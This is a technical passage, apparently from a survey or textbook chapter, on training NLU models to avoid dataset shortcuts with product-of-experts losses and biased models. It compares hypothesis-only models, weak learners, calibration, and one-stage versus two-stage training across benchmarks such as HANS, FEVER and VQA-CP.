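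A hypothesis-only model cannot represent word overlap, and it may also learn things that are not shortcuts. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) points out that world knowledge can help to judge a hypothesis without its premise, and that using it may be a legitimate part of understanding language. The product of experts treats this knowledge like any other hypothesis-only cue.

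How the biased model is trained also affects how well it learns the shortcuts. The recurrent network of Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% on SNLI, seven points more than the BERT model in the table above, although both received only the hypothesis. If the biased model misses a cue, the product does not keep the main model from learning it.

### A small model

Sanh and colleagues wanted to build a biased model without having to know the shortcut. They assumed that a network with very little capacity learns mainly surface patterns, and called such a network a *weak learner*. They used TinyBERT, which has two layers and 4 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on the same complete examples as the main model. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time, so it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the others.

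To see what else the biased model had learned, they sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. One such hypothesis was "Jon didn't say anything", which follows from a premise describing Jon as standing in silence. It had predicted entailment for another 51%, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words.

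The negation result is convincing, but five shared words is a loose criterion because two long sentences can easily share that many common words. Sanh and colleagues were looking for shortcuts already known from earlier work. They noticed by chance that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led the weak learner to predict contradiction, so it probably uses other patterns that nobody has catalogued.

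They then tested the method on a shortcut of known strength. They added a digit to the hypothesis in each of 20,000 MNLI training examples, as in the Indicator test, but varied how often the digit named the correct label. When it was right in at least 60% of the examples, ordinary training lost accuracy faster than the product did as the shortcut grew stronger. Close to 100%, the product failed too, because almost no examples had a wrong digit.

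The digits in the evaluation data were supposedly random, yet the weak learner's accuracy fell to 0% when the digit was right in 90% of the training examples. A model that follows random digits should still get about a third of the answers right. The 0% score suggests that the evaluation digits were always wrong, which would make the test harsher than described and would also reward over-correction.

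Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on real data, once with the product alone and once with the product plus ordinary cross-entropy on the main model's own prediction, weighted by 0.3. The figures are means over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, mean of halves | MNLI hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (biased model) | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
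| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| BERT, product | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| BERT, product and cross-entropy | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

The product more than doubled accuracy on non-entailed pairs but lowered it by 17 points on entailed ones. On the mismatched hard set, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.6%, even though the weak learner clearly uses negation. The hypothesis-only model of Xiong and colleagues raised accuracy by 2.6 points on a hard set with almost the same baseline. With a weak learner, the developer does not have to name the shortcut but has little control over which shortcuts the product removes.

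### Adding ordinary cross-entropy

The extra cross-entropy term helps the main model learn more from shortcut examples. In the earlier example, where the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 80% and the main model gives it 50%, the product's loss has a gradient of −0.11 on that label's logit. The extra term adds 0.3 × (−0.50) = −0.15, for a total of −0.26.

Its effect on the theoretical optimum is much smaller. In the earlier example of over-correction, it raises the best main model's probability for label 1 only from about 6% to about 8%, so an unrestricted model would over-correct nearly as much. The large changes in the table therefore probably come from what BERT learns within three epochs rather than from a different optimum.

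On HANS, the added cross-entropy term raised accuracy on entailed pairs by 13 points and lowered it on non-entailed pairs by 15, so the mean barely changed. Giving cross-entropy more weight raised MNLI accuracy further and lowered HANS accuracy. There was a similar trade-off on FEVER. The product alone raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered ordinary FEVER accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0%. With the extra term, the scores were 57.9% and 85.3%.

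In other cases the term improved both kinds of accuracy. On Adversarial SQuAD, F1 was 54.0 with ordinary training, 54.9 with the product and 56.8 with both losses. Using both losses also gave a higher F1 on ordinary questions than the product alone. For BERT trained on SNLI, accuracy on the hard set was 81.2% with ordinary training, 78.1% with the product and 82.0% with both losses. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak learner sometimes picks up useful information, which the main model should not lose entirely.

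### How small the biased model should be

Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with biased models of up to 41.4 million parameters. As the biased model grew, the main model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose up to a point, while its MNLI accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply. With the largest biased model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones. Its MNLI accuracy was 28%, below the one-third expected from random guessing among three labels, so it had learned to predict against the biased model.

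A larger biased model gets more training examples right with high confidence, so its confident errors come to dominate the main model's training. Sanh and colleagues located the examples behind these errors on an existing map of how BERT-like models learn a dataset. They fell in the "hard-to-learn" region, which contains many mislabelled examples, so the main model may partly be learning annotation mistakes.

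Researchers could detect a collapse this severe with an ordinary development set, but they could not use it to find which of the smaller sizes gives the best out-of-distribution accuracy, because in-distribution accuracy falls as the biased model grows.

### A full-size model trained on few examples

Another way to get a weak learner is to keep the same architecture but train it on less data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a second BERT-base on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. This model then predicted the labels of training examples it had not seen, so it could not rely on memorised labels.

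They based this on an experiment with an artificial marker, which they added to 30% of the MNLI hypotheses and which usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT classified almost all examples correctly when the marker was right and almost none when the marker was wrong, so it learned the shortcut well before it learned the task.

But stopping early was not enough. After one pass through 5,000 examples, BERT followed the marker but typically gave its predicted label a probability of only about 0.4, barely more than a uniform guess, and multiplying by such a flat prediction changes little. After three passes through 2,000 examples, the model followed the marker with high confidence.

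Utama and colleagues turned this into a rule that needs no challenge data. They choose the number of examples and epochs so that the biased model gets 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right and gives more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. For QQP, 500 examples and four epochs were enough.

A sample this small could easily produce a different biased model each time. To check, they trained ten models with different samples and starting weights, and split the MNLI development set by whether a simple overlap classifier got each example right. The models' accuracy was 79% to 85% on the examples the classifier got right and 56% to 59% on the rest. When the split used a hypothesis-only classifier instead, the ranges were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The models therefore use both shortcuts fairly consistently. But 56% to 59% is far above the one third expected from guessing,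 so the models have also learned some of the task. They also report one rare run that never got beyond guessing, which a developer would notice and discard.

Product-of-experts training with this biased model brought BERT to 68.5% on HANS, about the same as with the overlap features of Clark and colleagues (67.9%). MNLI accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.7%. The drop was larger on QQP, where F1 on duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4. On PAWS, F1 rose from 17.6 to 69.4 for non-duplicates but fell from 48.7 to 44.1 for duplicates. This main model labels pairs as non-duplicates much more often, including many real paraphrases.

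To reduce the loss in accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the biased model during training, a method they call *annealing*. They raise its probabilities to a power α and renormalise, lowering α steadily from 1 to 0.8. At α = 0.8, a prediction of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes about (0.73, 0.14, 0.14). Annealing raised MNLI accuracy to 81.9% but lowered HANS accuracy to 66.8%. In a test on QQP that used reweighting instead of the product, lowering α to 0 returned the main model's PAWS scores to those of a model trained without debiasing. This shows that BERT quickly relearns a shortcut when the correction is removed, even late in training.

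A biased model that captures several shortcuts might also help on datasets not designed as challenges. Utama and colleagues trained on MNLI and tested on four other NLI datasets, using a loss that softens the training targets instead of multiplying predictions. The gain over ordinary training averaged 1.1 points with the few-example biased model and 0.4 with one aimed only at word overlap. These differences are small, and the experiment did not test product of experts.

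### Calibrating the biased model

Utama and colleagues deliberately select an overconfident biased model, although the optimum derived earlier implies that overconfidence leads to over-correction.

Xiong and colleagues prove a version of this for two equally common labels. Once the biased model's calibration error passes a threshold, any further error lowers the share of examples where the main model gives the answer supported by evidence outside the shortcut. The threshold is lower when that evidence leaves the label uncertain, as is common in NLI, where people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another.

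They add a calibration step between the two training stages and compare two methods, neither of which needs challenge data. *Temperature scaling* divides all the biased model's logits by one learned number, which changes the model's confidence but never its predicted label. *Dirichlet calibration* applies a learned linear transformation to the logarithms of the biased model's probabilities, so it can correct each label separately and may change the prediction.

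The table gives the calibration error on the training data. This error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probability of a label and how often that label is correct.

| Biased model | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, FEVER | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Overlap features, MNLI | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Hypothesis only, MNLI | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
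| BERT trained on few examples, MNLI | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The hypothesis-only model started with the smallest error, which fits the earlier result that calibrating it left accuracy on the classifier-based hard set unchanged. For the few-example model, Dirichlet calibration raised the main model's HANS accuracy from 69.0% to 70.7% and its MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3%. The HANS gain is within the variation between runs, but the MNLI gain is several times larger than that variation. It seems best to train the biased model until it relies firmly on the shortcut and then correct its confidence.

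Annealing is closely related to temperature scaling, since raising probabilities to the power 0.8 is the same as using a temperature of 1.25. Xiong and colleagues tried fixed temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5 and found that the main model's in-distribution accuracy rose as the biased model became less confident. Part of annealing's benefit may therefore come from correcting the biased model's overconfidence.

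The gains on FEVER should be read with more caution, because some of Dirichlet calibration's advantage over temperature scaling may come from handling label frequencies better. Temperature scaling raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric only from 62.0% to 63.3% and lowered in-distribution accuracy by two points, while Dirichlet calibration raised both by three to four points. Some FEVER labels are more common than others, and their proportions differ between the training and development sets. Unlike temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration can shift probability towards a particular label.

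### When the biased model is right but the example is not biased

Even a calibrated biased model's prediction does not show how the main model would solve an example. The product still reduces an example's influence whenever the biased model is confidently right, on the assumption that the main model would otherwise solve the example in the same way. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) questions this assumption, citing a 2021 study by Amirkhani and Pilehvar in which the main model often did not follow the biased model on examples that count as biased. If the main model already solves such an example by comparing the two sentences, reducing the example's influence wastes good training data.

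Their remedy is to check whether the two models rely on the same words. For each token, they multiply the token's input vector by the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to that vector, and take the length of the result. A large value means that the token has a strong influence on the prediction. The cosine similarity ρ between the two models' lists of values lies between 0 and 1, and it determines how the loss mixes the product with ordinary cross-entropy:

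*L* = ρ\* · *L*(product) + α · (1 − ρ\*) · *L*(cross-entropy), where ρ\* = ρ^(*e*ₜ^β)

Here *e*ₜ is the ensemble's probability for the correct label, and α and β are constants. Suppose β = 1 and the models rely on different words, with ρ = 0.3. If the ensemble gives the correct label a probability of 90%, ρ\* is 0.34 and cross-entropy dominates, so the example keeps much of its influence. If the probability is 10%, ρ\* is 0.89 and the loss is close to that of the plain product, with which the model already learns strongly from such examples.

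With TinyBERT as the biased model, this loss gave 68.1% on HANS and 82.8% on MNLI. In the same study, Sanh and colleagues' code gave 68.0% and 81.1% for the product alone, and 66.6% and 83.3% for the product with cross-entropy. The new loss therefore matches the product alone on HANS and scores 1.7 points higher on MNLI. When trained on FEVER with a claim-only biased model, it scored 67.0% on FEVER-Symmetric, compared with 65.2% without the similarity term. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score (2.0 and 2.3 points).

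These results only moderately support the objection. Two models can also rely on the same words for different reasons. For example, a model that has learned "not" as a shortcut and one that compares the negation with the premise would both give "not" a high value.

In the FEVER experiment, using the claim-only model instead of TinyBERT as the biased model raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 62.6% to 65.2% when the main model was trained with the product of experts plus cross-entropy. The weight of the cross-entropy term may have differed between the two setups, but the result agrees with the hard-set results for MNLI. When the shortcut is known, a biased model that targets it works at least as well as a general weak learner.

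### One biased model for each label

In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) attribute some of the biased model's errors to softmax. When a three-label classifier lowers the probability of one label, the others must rise, so an example without any shortcut can still receive a confident prediction. They replace the classifier with one small yes-or-no model per label, such as "contradiction or not". Each model's training gives extra weight to examples of its own label that are easy for an ordinary TinyBERT, and to examples of other labels that are hard for it. A softmax over the models' outputs gives the biased prediction.

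BERT trained against these models scored 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, compared with 67.9% and 83.1% without either change. Using only the separate models gave 70.0% on HANS, and using only the extra weights gave 68.5%. The chosen weighting strength was also the best value in a sweep that included HANS, so the 72.6% may be slightly optimistic. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 58.1%, still below the roughly 69% a model would get by labeling every pair as not a paraphrase.

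### What agreement with the biased model measures

Most of these studies evaluate the main model on challenge sets. Mathew measured how often the main model and a hypothesis-only model chose the same label on the ordinary SNLI test set. Mathew's loss weights examples instead of multiplying predictions. With this loss, agreement fell to 45.0%, from 49.9% with ordinary training, while accuracy hardly changed (89.3% and 89.1%). Mathew concludes that the main model relies less on the shortcut.

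The hypothesis-only model was unusually weak. Mathew reports its accuracy as 45.8% in the results table but 57.7% in the text. He also attributes the 57.7% figure to Poliak and colleagues, who reported 69.0%. The bag-of-words classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0%.

Mathew gives two accuracies for the biased model, 57.7% and 45.8%, and only the lower one fits the reported agreement of 45.0% with the main model. The main model is right on 89.1% of the test examples. If the biased model were right on 57.7%, both would be right on at least 46.8% of the examples and would therefore agree on at least that many. The biased model must have been the one with 45.8% accuracy. It missed many of the cues that other hypothesis-only models find, so the agreement score doesn't show whether the main model uses those cues.

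Agreement is also hard to interpret because the biased model is sometimes right. A perfect classifier would agree with it on 45.8% of the examples. A classifier with 89.1% accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the biased model's predictions would agree on about 44%. The measured 45.0% is close to both, so the main model's remaining errors are probably no longer related to the predictions of this particular biased model.

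However, a correct answer affects the score the same way whether it comes from the shortcut or from comparing the sentences. The score would also fall if the main model over-corrected and rejected some of the biased model's correct answers. The SNLI hard set or HANS would have tested robustness more directly, but Mathew used neither. The closest substitute was a set of 150 SNLI test pairs with both a negation and high word overlap. Accuracy on this set rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

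## Training both models at once: the losses and where gradients flow

In two-stage training, the main model learns against the biased model's logits, which are stored and fixed. In one-stage training, both models process the same batch at every step and both learn from it, so no logits need to be stored. This takes a single training run, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give as its practical advantage, and it allows the two models to share encoder layers. But the developer has to decide which loss can update which parameters.

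### One training step

The objective adds a second loss to the ensemble loss:

*L* = −log *e*ₜ − λ · log *b*ₜ

The first term is the cross-entropy of the ensemble prediction, as before. The second is the biased model's own cross-entropy, and λ is its weight. Wang and colleagues weight the two losses equally (λ = 1), while Clark and colleagues use λ = 0.2 in their 2020 paper. With shared layers, one training step looks like this:

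```
h = shared_layers(x)
v = main_head(upper_layers(h))          # main logits
u = biased_head(gate_1(h))              # biased logits

ensemble_loss = cross_entropy(gate_2(u) + v, y)
biased_loss   = cross_entropy(u, y)

loss = ensemble_loss + λ * biased_loss
update all parameters with the gradient of loss
```

Each gate either applies a stop-gradient or does nothing. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. At gate 1, it keeps the biased classifier from changing the shared layers, and at gate 2, it keeps the ensemble loss from changing the biased model. If the biased model has its own input and shares no layers, only gate 2 matters. After training, the developer deletes `biased_head` and predicts from `v` alone.

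### Why the biased model needs its own loss

The ensemble loss depends only on the sum of the two models' logits, so it doesn't determine which model learns the shortcut. Biased logits of (2, 0) with main logits of (0, 0) give the same product as biased logits of (0, 0) with main logits of (2, 0), but the main model has learned the shortcut only in the second case.

Suppose a shortcut predicts label 1 for a group of examples with two possible labels. It is right 88% of the time, and nothing else in those examples indicates the label. The table gives the average losses for three ways of splitting the logits.

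| Biased logits | Main logits | Ensemble probability of label 1 | Ensemble loss | Biased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 88% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 88% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| (5, 0) | (−3, 0) | 88% | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Only the biased loss differs between the rows, and it is lowest when the biased model accounts for the whole shortcut and no more. In the last row, the biased model is overconfident, and the main model compensates by predicting against the shortcut. The main model would therefore over-correct once the biased model was removed.

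The ensemble loss has the same gradient with respect to both models' logits, so with this loss alone, the shortcut would end up in whichever model happened to learn it faster.

This problem also occurs in practice in ordinary ensembles. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) trained groups of image classifiers as a product of experts, varying the mix of ensemble loss and individual losses. An ensemble of four large networks had an error rate of 22.1% when trained on the ensemble loss alone, compared with 17.8% when each network trained on its own loss. Under the ensemble loss, one network accounted for nearly all of the ensemble's performance, while the others stayed close to their starting weights. The network that led after the third epoch still led at the end of training. Ensembles of very small networks did not show this effect.

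The opposite-logits case in the last row also has a counterpart in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023), which describes networks whose outputs shift in opposite directions while their average stays the same. The clearest evidence came from regression, where subtracting a constant offset from each network's output removed about half the apparent disagreement between jointly trained networks. Dropping some networks at test time also raised the error sharply.

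That last result matters most for one-stage debiasing, because the method involves dropping a model. Webb and colleagues found that a small share of individual loss was enough to make an ensemble of 256 tiny networks robust to dropped members. Their networks were all alike, though, and any of them could be dropped. In debiasing, the models have different roles, and the individual loss goes to the biased model.

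A more direct test comes from *visual question answering* (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image. The shortcut is to answer from the question alone, for example by saying "yellow" whenever asked the colour of a banana. In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) trained a question-only branch together with the main model and tested on VQA-CP v2, a dataset whose training and test questions have different typical answers. The table shows accuracy for three architectures of the main model.

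| Architecture | Ordinary training | RUBi without the branch's own loss | RUBi with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own baseline | 38.5% | 46.1% | 47.1% |
| Stacked attention | 25.0% | 37.0% | 37.6% |
| Bottom-up and top-down attention | 39.7% | 39.5% | 44.2% |

On the third architecture, the method gave no improvement without the second loss. On the other two, the second loss added a point or less, so the ensemble loss can sometimes produce a usable split by itself. However, RUBi passes the branch's output through a sigmoid to get a mask between 0 and 1, then multiplies the main model's scores by that mask instead of multiplying probabilities. The logits therefore don't add up, and the ambiguity takes a different form.

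In theory, the size of λ hardly matters as long as it is positive. An unrestricted main model can compensate for whatever the biased model predicts, so the biased loss alone determines the biased model, exactly as in two-stage training. This holds with or without a stop-gradient at gate 2. In practice, λ and the gates matter because the models have limited capacity, share parameters and stop training before they reach the optimum.

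### Three gradient designs

The main one-stage methods set the two gates differently.

| Method | Can the biased loss change shared layers? | Can the ensemble loss change the biased model? | What the design protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | no | no | shared layers learning shortcut features for the biased classifier |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | no | the biased model adapting to the main model's errors |
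| Clark and colleagues (2020) | yes | yes | the biased model learning everything it can, including the real task |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do not backpropagate the biased loss into any parameters shared with the main model, to keep the main model from learning the shortcut through them. Their gradient formula for the ensemble loss also treats the biased prediction as a constant. The shared layers therefore learn only from the ensemble loss, and only through the main model. The drawback is that the biased classifier has to use features trained for another purpose. If those features stop encoding the shortcut, the biased prediction becomes less accurate and the correction weakens.

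Wang and colleagues remove the first restriction. Their biased model can adapt the shared layers, so it should capture the shortcut more fully, but the main model then builds on layers trained partly to detect that shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gives the correct label in the earlier example, where the biased model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient on the correct label's logit is −0.11 in the main model and −0.20 in the biased one, so the stronger training signal on this example comes from the biased model, which developers later discard. Wang and colleagues keep the second restriction and apply it to the attention weights that their method also corrects.

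Without that restriction, the biased model also learns from the ensemble's mistakes. Suppose label 2 is correct in the same example, so the shortcut fails. With λ = 0.2, the gradient on the biased logit for label 2 is −0.93 from the ensemble loss and −0.18 from the biased loss. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the ensemble's error, which the shortcut cannot fix. To reduce that error, the biased model has to learn some of the real task, if it has the capacity.

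The same connection can also have the opposite effect. If the main model already gives label 2 a probability of 99.8%, the ensemble's probability is also close to 1, and its gradient on the biased logit shrinks to about −0.01. The biased model then learns little from this example. This may explain why Clark and colleagues needed joint training. When they trained their lower-capacity model alone and froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance. They think the frozen model had learned far more than the shortcut, which steered the main model away from valid ways of solving the task.

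Joint training alone does not ensure that the biased model learns the shortcut and the main model learns the rest of the task. Clark and colleagues also tried two models of the same capacity, and the result was often worse than ordinary training. The biased model frequently matched or beat the main model on in-distribution data. When the capacities are equal, only the small extra loss distinguishes the two models, and that loss encourages the biased model to learn more of the task.

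RUBi uses another combination. Its main loss updates both models and the question encoder they share, while its question-only loss does not update that encoder. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) describes end-to-end training simply as propagating errors to the weak learner as well as the main model. "End-to-end" therefore covers designs with quite different gradients, and a developer who wants to reproduce a result has to check which parameters each loss updates.

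### A biased model that is still learning

The biased model's new classification head starts with small random weights, so its first predictions are close to uniform and barely affect the product. At the start of one-stage training, the main model therefore trains with ordinary cross-entropy on every example, including those with a shortcut.

This argument comes from the formula, not an experiment, but other evidence suggests that it matters. In experiments by Utama and colleagues, BERT learned an artificial marker well before it learned the task. A main model could therefore learn the shortcut in the first few hundred steps and have to unlearn it later. The pressure to unlearn it grows as the biased model becomes more confident, because the ensemble is overconfident when both models use the shortcut at full strength.

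How long this phase lasts depends on how quickly the biased model learns. Clark and colleagues gave their lower-capacity model for MNLI a learning rate of 0.001, twenty times that of BERT, because it had no pretraining. Increasing λ often doesn't speed up learning with the usual optimisers, because Adam and its variants divide each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its gradient. If a parameter receives only the biased loss, multiplying that loss by ten leaves its updates almost unchanged. Changing λ has a substantial effect only on parameters that receive both losses, such as shared layers or a biased model without a stop-gradient at gate 2. For other parameters, it is better to raise the learning rate or train the biased model alone for a short time first.

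In the first epoch of one-stage training, the biased model predicts each example before training on it, so it can't have memorised the label. A two-stage biased model that predicts its own training data may have memorised the labels, and so may a one-stage model from the second epoch. Because the main model starts learning before the biased model is finished, the developer can't calibrate the biased model first, as Xiong and colleagues do, or replace it if it has learned too much.

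### Results with both gradients blocked

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their method with BERT on all three kinds of challenge set. For FEVER, SNLI and the MNLI hard set, the biased model was a small network with three hidden layers whose only input was the claim or the hypothesis. For HANS, it used word-overlap features, grammatical features, and similarities between BERT's vectors for the two sentences. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the challenge set.

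| Training data and challenge set | Ordinary | Product | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | 86.0 / 56.5 | 86.5 / 66.3 | 83.1 / 64.0 |
| SNLI, hard set | 90.5 / 80.5 | 90.1 / 82.2 | 89.6 / 83.0 |
| MNLI (mismatched), hard set | 84.5 / 77.6 | 84.9 / 79.2 | 84.9 / 78.9 |
| MNLI (matched), HANS | 84.5 / 61.9 | 84.2 / 66.3 | 84.0 / 69.3 |

The one-stage product gained almost ten points on FEVER-Symmetric without scoring lower on ordinary data. The two-stage product of Xiong and colleagues started from the same 56.5% baseline but reached only 62.0%, or 65.9% with calibration. This comparison favours one-stage training, but the studies used different biased models and training settings. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues don't report how much their FEVER results varied between runs, and other studies found standard deviations of about two points on FEVER-Symmetric.

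The hard-set gains are smaller. On the official MNLI test data, where they submitted only their best model, the product gained 1.1 points on the mismatched hard set and lost almost nothing on the full set. Full-set accuracy fell more with a weaker main model, InferSent, an older recurrent network that encodes the two sentences separately. With it, the product raised accuracy on the SNLI hard set from 68.9% to 73.7% but lowered it on the full test set from 84.2% to 80.4%. The focal loss reached 73.1% on the hard set but lowered full-set accuracy to 73.5%.

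The HANS score of 66.3% is close to the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 for their two-stage product. The two halves of the test tell a different story:

| Method | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage product (2019): before → after | 98% → 65% | 26% → 71% |
| One-stage product: before → after | 98% → 96% | 25% → 37% |
| One-stage focal loss: before → after | 98% → 90% | 25% → 49% |

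The one-stage product barely hurt performance on the entailed pairs, but it also left most of the overlap shortcut in place. This might be because the main model starts with ordinary cross-entropy, or because its biased model is less confident than the 2019 one, which had different features and class weights. We can't determine from the scores which explanation is right.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied RUBi to the same tasks. It gained 1.1 points on FEVER-Symmetric, 0.1 on the SNLI hard set and nothing on HANS. Training two models together is evidently not enough, and how their predictions are combined matters a great deal.

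The method can also handle several shortcuts by using one biased model for each and multiplying all their predictions with the main model's. When trained with only a hypothesis-only model, the main model scored 79.2% on the MNLI hard set and 60.4% on HANS; the HANS score was slightly below that of ordinary training. With only the overlap model, it scored 77.9% and 66.3%. With both, it scored 78.6% and 68.0%, so it kept most of each gain. If the two biased models had relied on the same cue, their product would have counted it twice.

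Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets to see whether the gains carry over to data not built around one shortcut. The product of experts raised accuracy on ten of them by 0.2 to 3.8 points and slightly lowered it on the two MNLI sets, whose shortcuts are similar to SNLI's. But the researchers chose the strength of the biased model for each dataset using development data from that dataset, which relaxes the rule against using out-of-distribution examples.

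None of these experiments compares one-stage and two-stage training on the same pair of models. Mendelson and Belinkov made that comparison with the debiased focal loss, using TinyBERT as the biased model and five runs for each setting. On non-entailed HANS pairs that test general word overlap, two-stage training scored 75.3% and one-stage training 74.0%. On pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, two-stage training scored 45.9% and one-stage training 57.6%, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 9.6 points. The second difference may be real, but five runs with this much variation are weak evidence. The result also might not hold for product-of-experts training.

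### Mixed capacity ensembles

In 2020, Clark and colleagues introduced *mixed capacity ensembling*, which trains a lower-capacity and a higher-capacity model jointly without specifying the shortcut. It relies on the difference in capacity and the small weight of 0.2 to move simple patterns into the lower-capacity model. They recognized that this might not separate the models cleanly, so they added a constraint.

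In the earlier example, where "not" is the only evidence and implies an 80% chance of contradiction, each model can learn the cue at half strength and predict about (0.59, 0.21, 0.21). Their product is then exactly (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the ensemble loss is at its minimum even though the main model uses the shortcut. The biased loss is 0.10 higher than if the smaller model used the cue fully, but after multiplication by 0.2 the penalty is only 0.02.

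The constraint rules out half-strength predictions because each model must make the best prediction that its own features allow. If both models' features contain the cue, both models use it at full strength. The ensemble is then overconfident, and its loss rises by 0.22, about ten times the penalty for half-strength predictions. Training can avoid this by removing the cue from one model's features. The aim is *conditional independence* between the two models' features, given the label. The argument from Bayes' rule assumed this independence, whereas here the training procedure encourages it.

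In each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Each model turns every example in the batch into a short feature vector, with one number per label.
2. For each model separately, a solver fits a small linear classifier that predicts the batch's labels from these features as well as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution from jumping when the features change slightly.
3. The ensemble multiplies the two classifiers' predictions and the class prior. The loss is the ensemble's cross-entropy plus 0.2 times that of the lower-capacity model.
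4. The gradient flows back through the solution of step 2 into both models.

This is *bi-level optimisation*, because the outer loss depends on the solution of an inner minimisation problem. Changing a model's features affects the loss both directly and by changing the best classifier, and step 4 accounts for both effects. Solving the inner problem requires a representative sample of every label, so Clark and colleagues used batches of at least 256 examples with all classes well represented. Training BERT took about 1.3 times as long. At test time the labels are unknown, so the main model uses a classifier fitted beforehand to a large sample of training data.

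On MNLI, the lower-capacity model was a separate network that compares the words of the two sentences. Earlier attempts to use features from BERT's own layers had failed. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Training | MNLI hard set | HANS | MNLI (mismatched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 61.0% | 84.3% |
| Joint product without the constraint | 77.2% | 64.3% | 83.4% |
| Constraint, inner solution treated as constant | 76.4% | 62.2% | 83.9% |
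| Constraint with full gradient | 77.6% | 64.4% | 83.3% |

Nearly all of the gain here comes from joint training with the small extra loss. The constraint adds little, and a version that leaves out how the inner solution changes does worse than no constraint.

The results on VQA-CP v2 are very different. The lower-capacity model is a classifier on the main model's intermediate representations of the question and the image, so the two models share layers. Clark and colleagues also added *answer pruning*. At test time, they rule out any answer that the lower-capacity model gives a very low probability, and the main model selects from the rest. With pruning, the plain joint product scored 59.1%, or 65.4% with a tuned weight, compared with 68.4% with the constraint and 57.7% for ordinary training.

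Pruning keeps the biased model in use after training, however. Without it, the main model works alone, as it does in the other methods:

| Training | λ | Out-of-distribution, pruned | Out-of-distribution, main model alone | In-distribution, main model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 57.7% | 77.0% |
| Joint product without the constraint | 0.2 | 59.1% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Joint product without the constraint | 0.1 | 65.4% | 55.8% | 66.0% |
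| Constraint, inner solution treated as constant | 0.2 | 61.6% | 47.6% | 55.5% |
| Constraint with full gradient | 0.2 | 68.4% | 66.1% | 72.7% |

Used alone, the main model from the plain joint product was 20 points worse than an ordinary one, and slightly worse even with a tuned weight. Its in-distribution accuracy also fell sharply, so it had lost more than a shortcut. The lower-capacity model had probably taken over part of the real task, such as recognising that a "how many" question needs a number. It was certainly strong enough to do so, since it reached 67% on the standard VQA data when trained alone, compared with 73.4% for the full model. Halving λ reduces the training pressure on it to take over so much, which fits the improvement in the third row.

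The weight therefore matters a great deal when the biased model is strong, and Clark and colleagues chose it using out-of-distribution development data. An advantage of the constraint is that the same value, 0.2, worked on all their tasks, whereas the unconstrained version needed a different value for VQA-CP.

The VQA-CP and MNLI experiments also differ in the task, the number of possible answers and the strength of the biased model, so they don't establish that joint training needs the constraint whenever the models share layers. In Clark and colleagues' image experiment, the models shared layers but the constraint lowered accuracy slightly. They attached the lower-capacity classifier to an early layer of an animal classifier and tested on photographs with misleading backgrounds. On the hardest of these, accuracy was 78.4% with ordinary training, 81.0% with the plain joint product and 80.0%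 with the constraint. They suspect that the constraint failed because the model fitted its training data almost perfectly, which leaves the inner problem without a well-behaved solution.

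## Placing the biased classifier on the main model's lower layers

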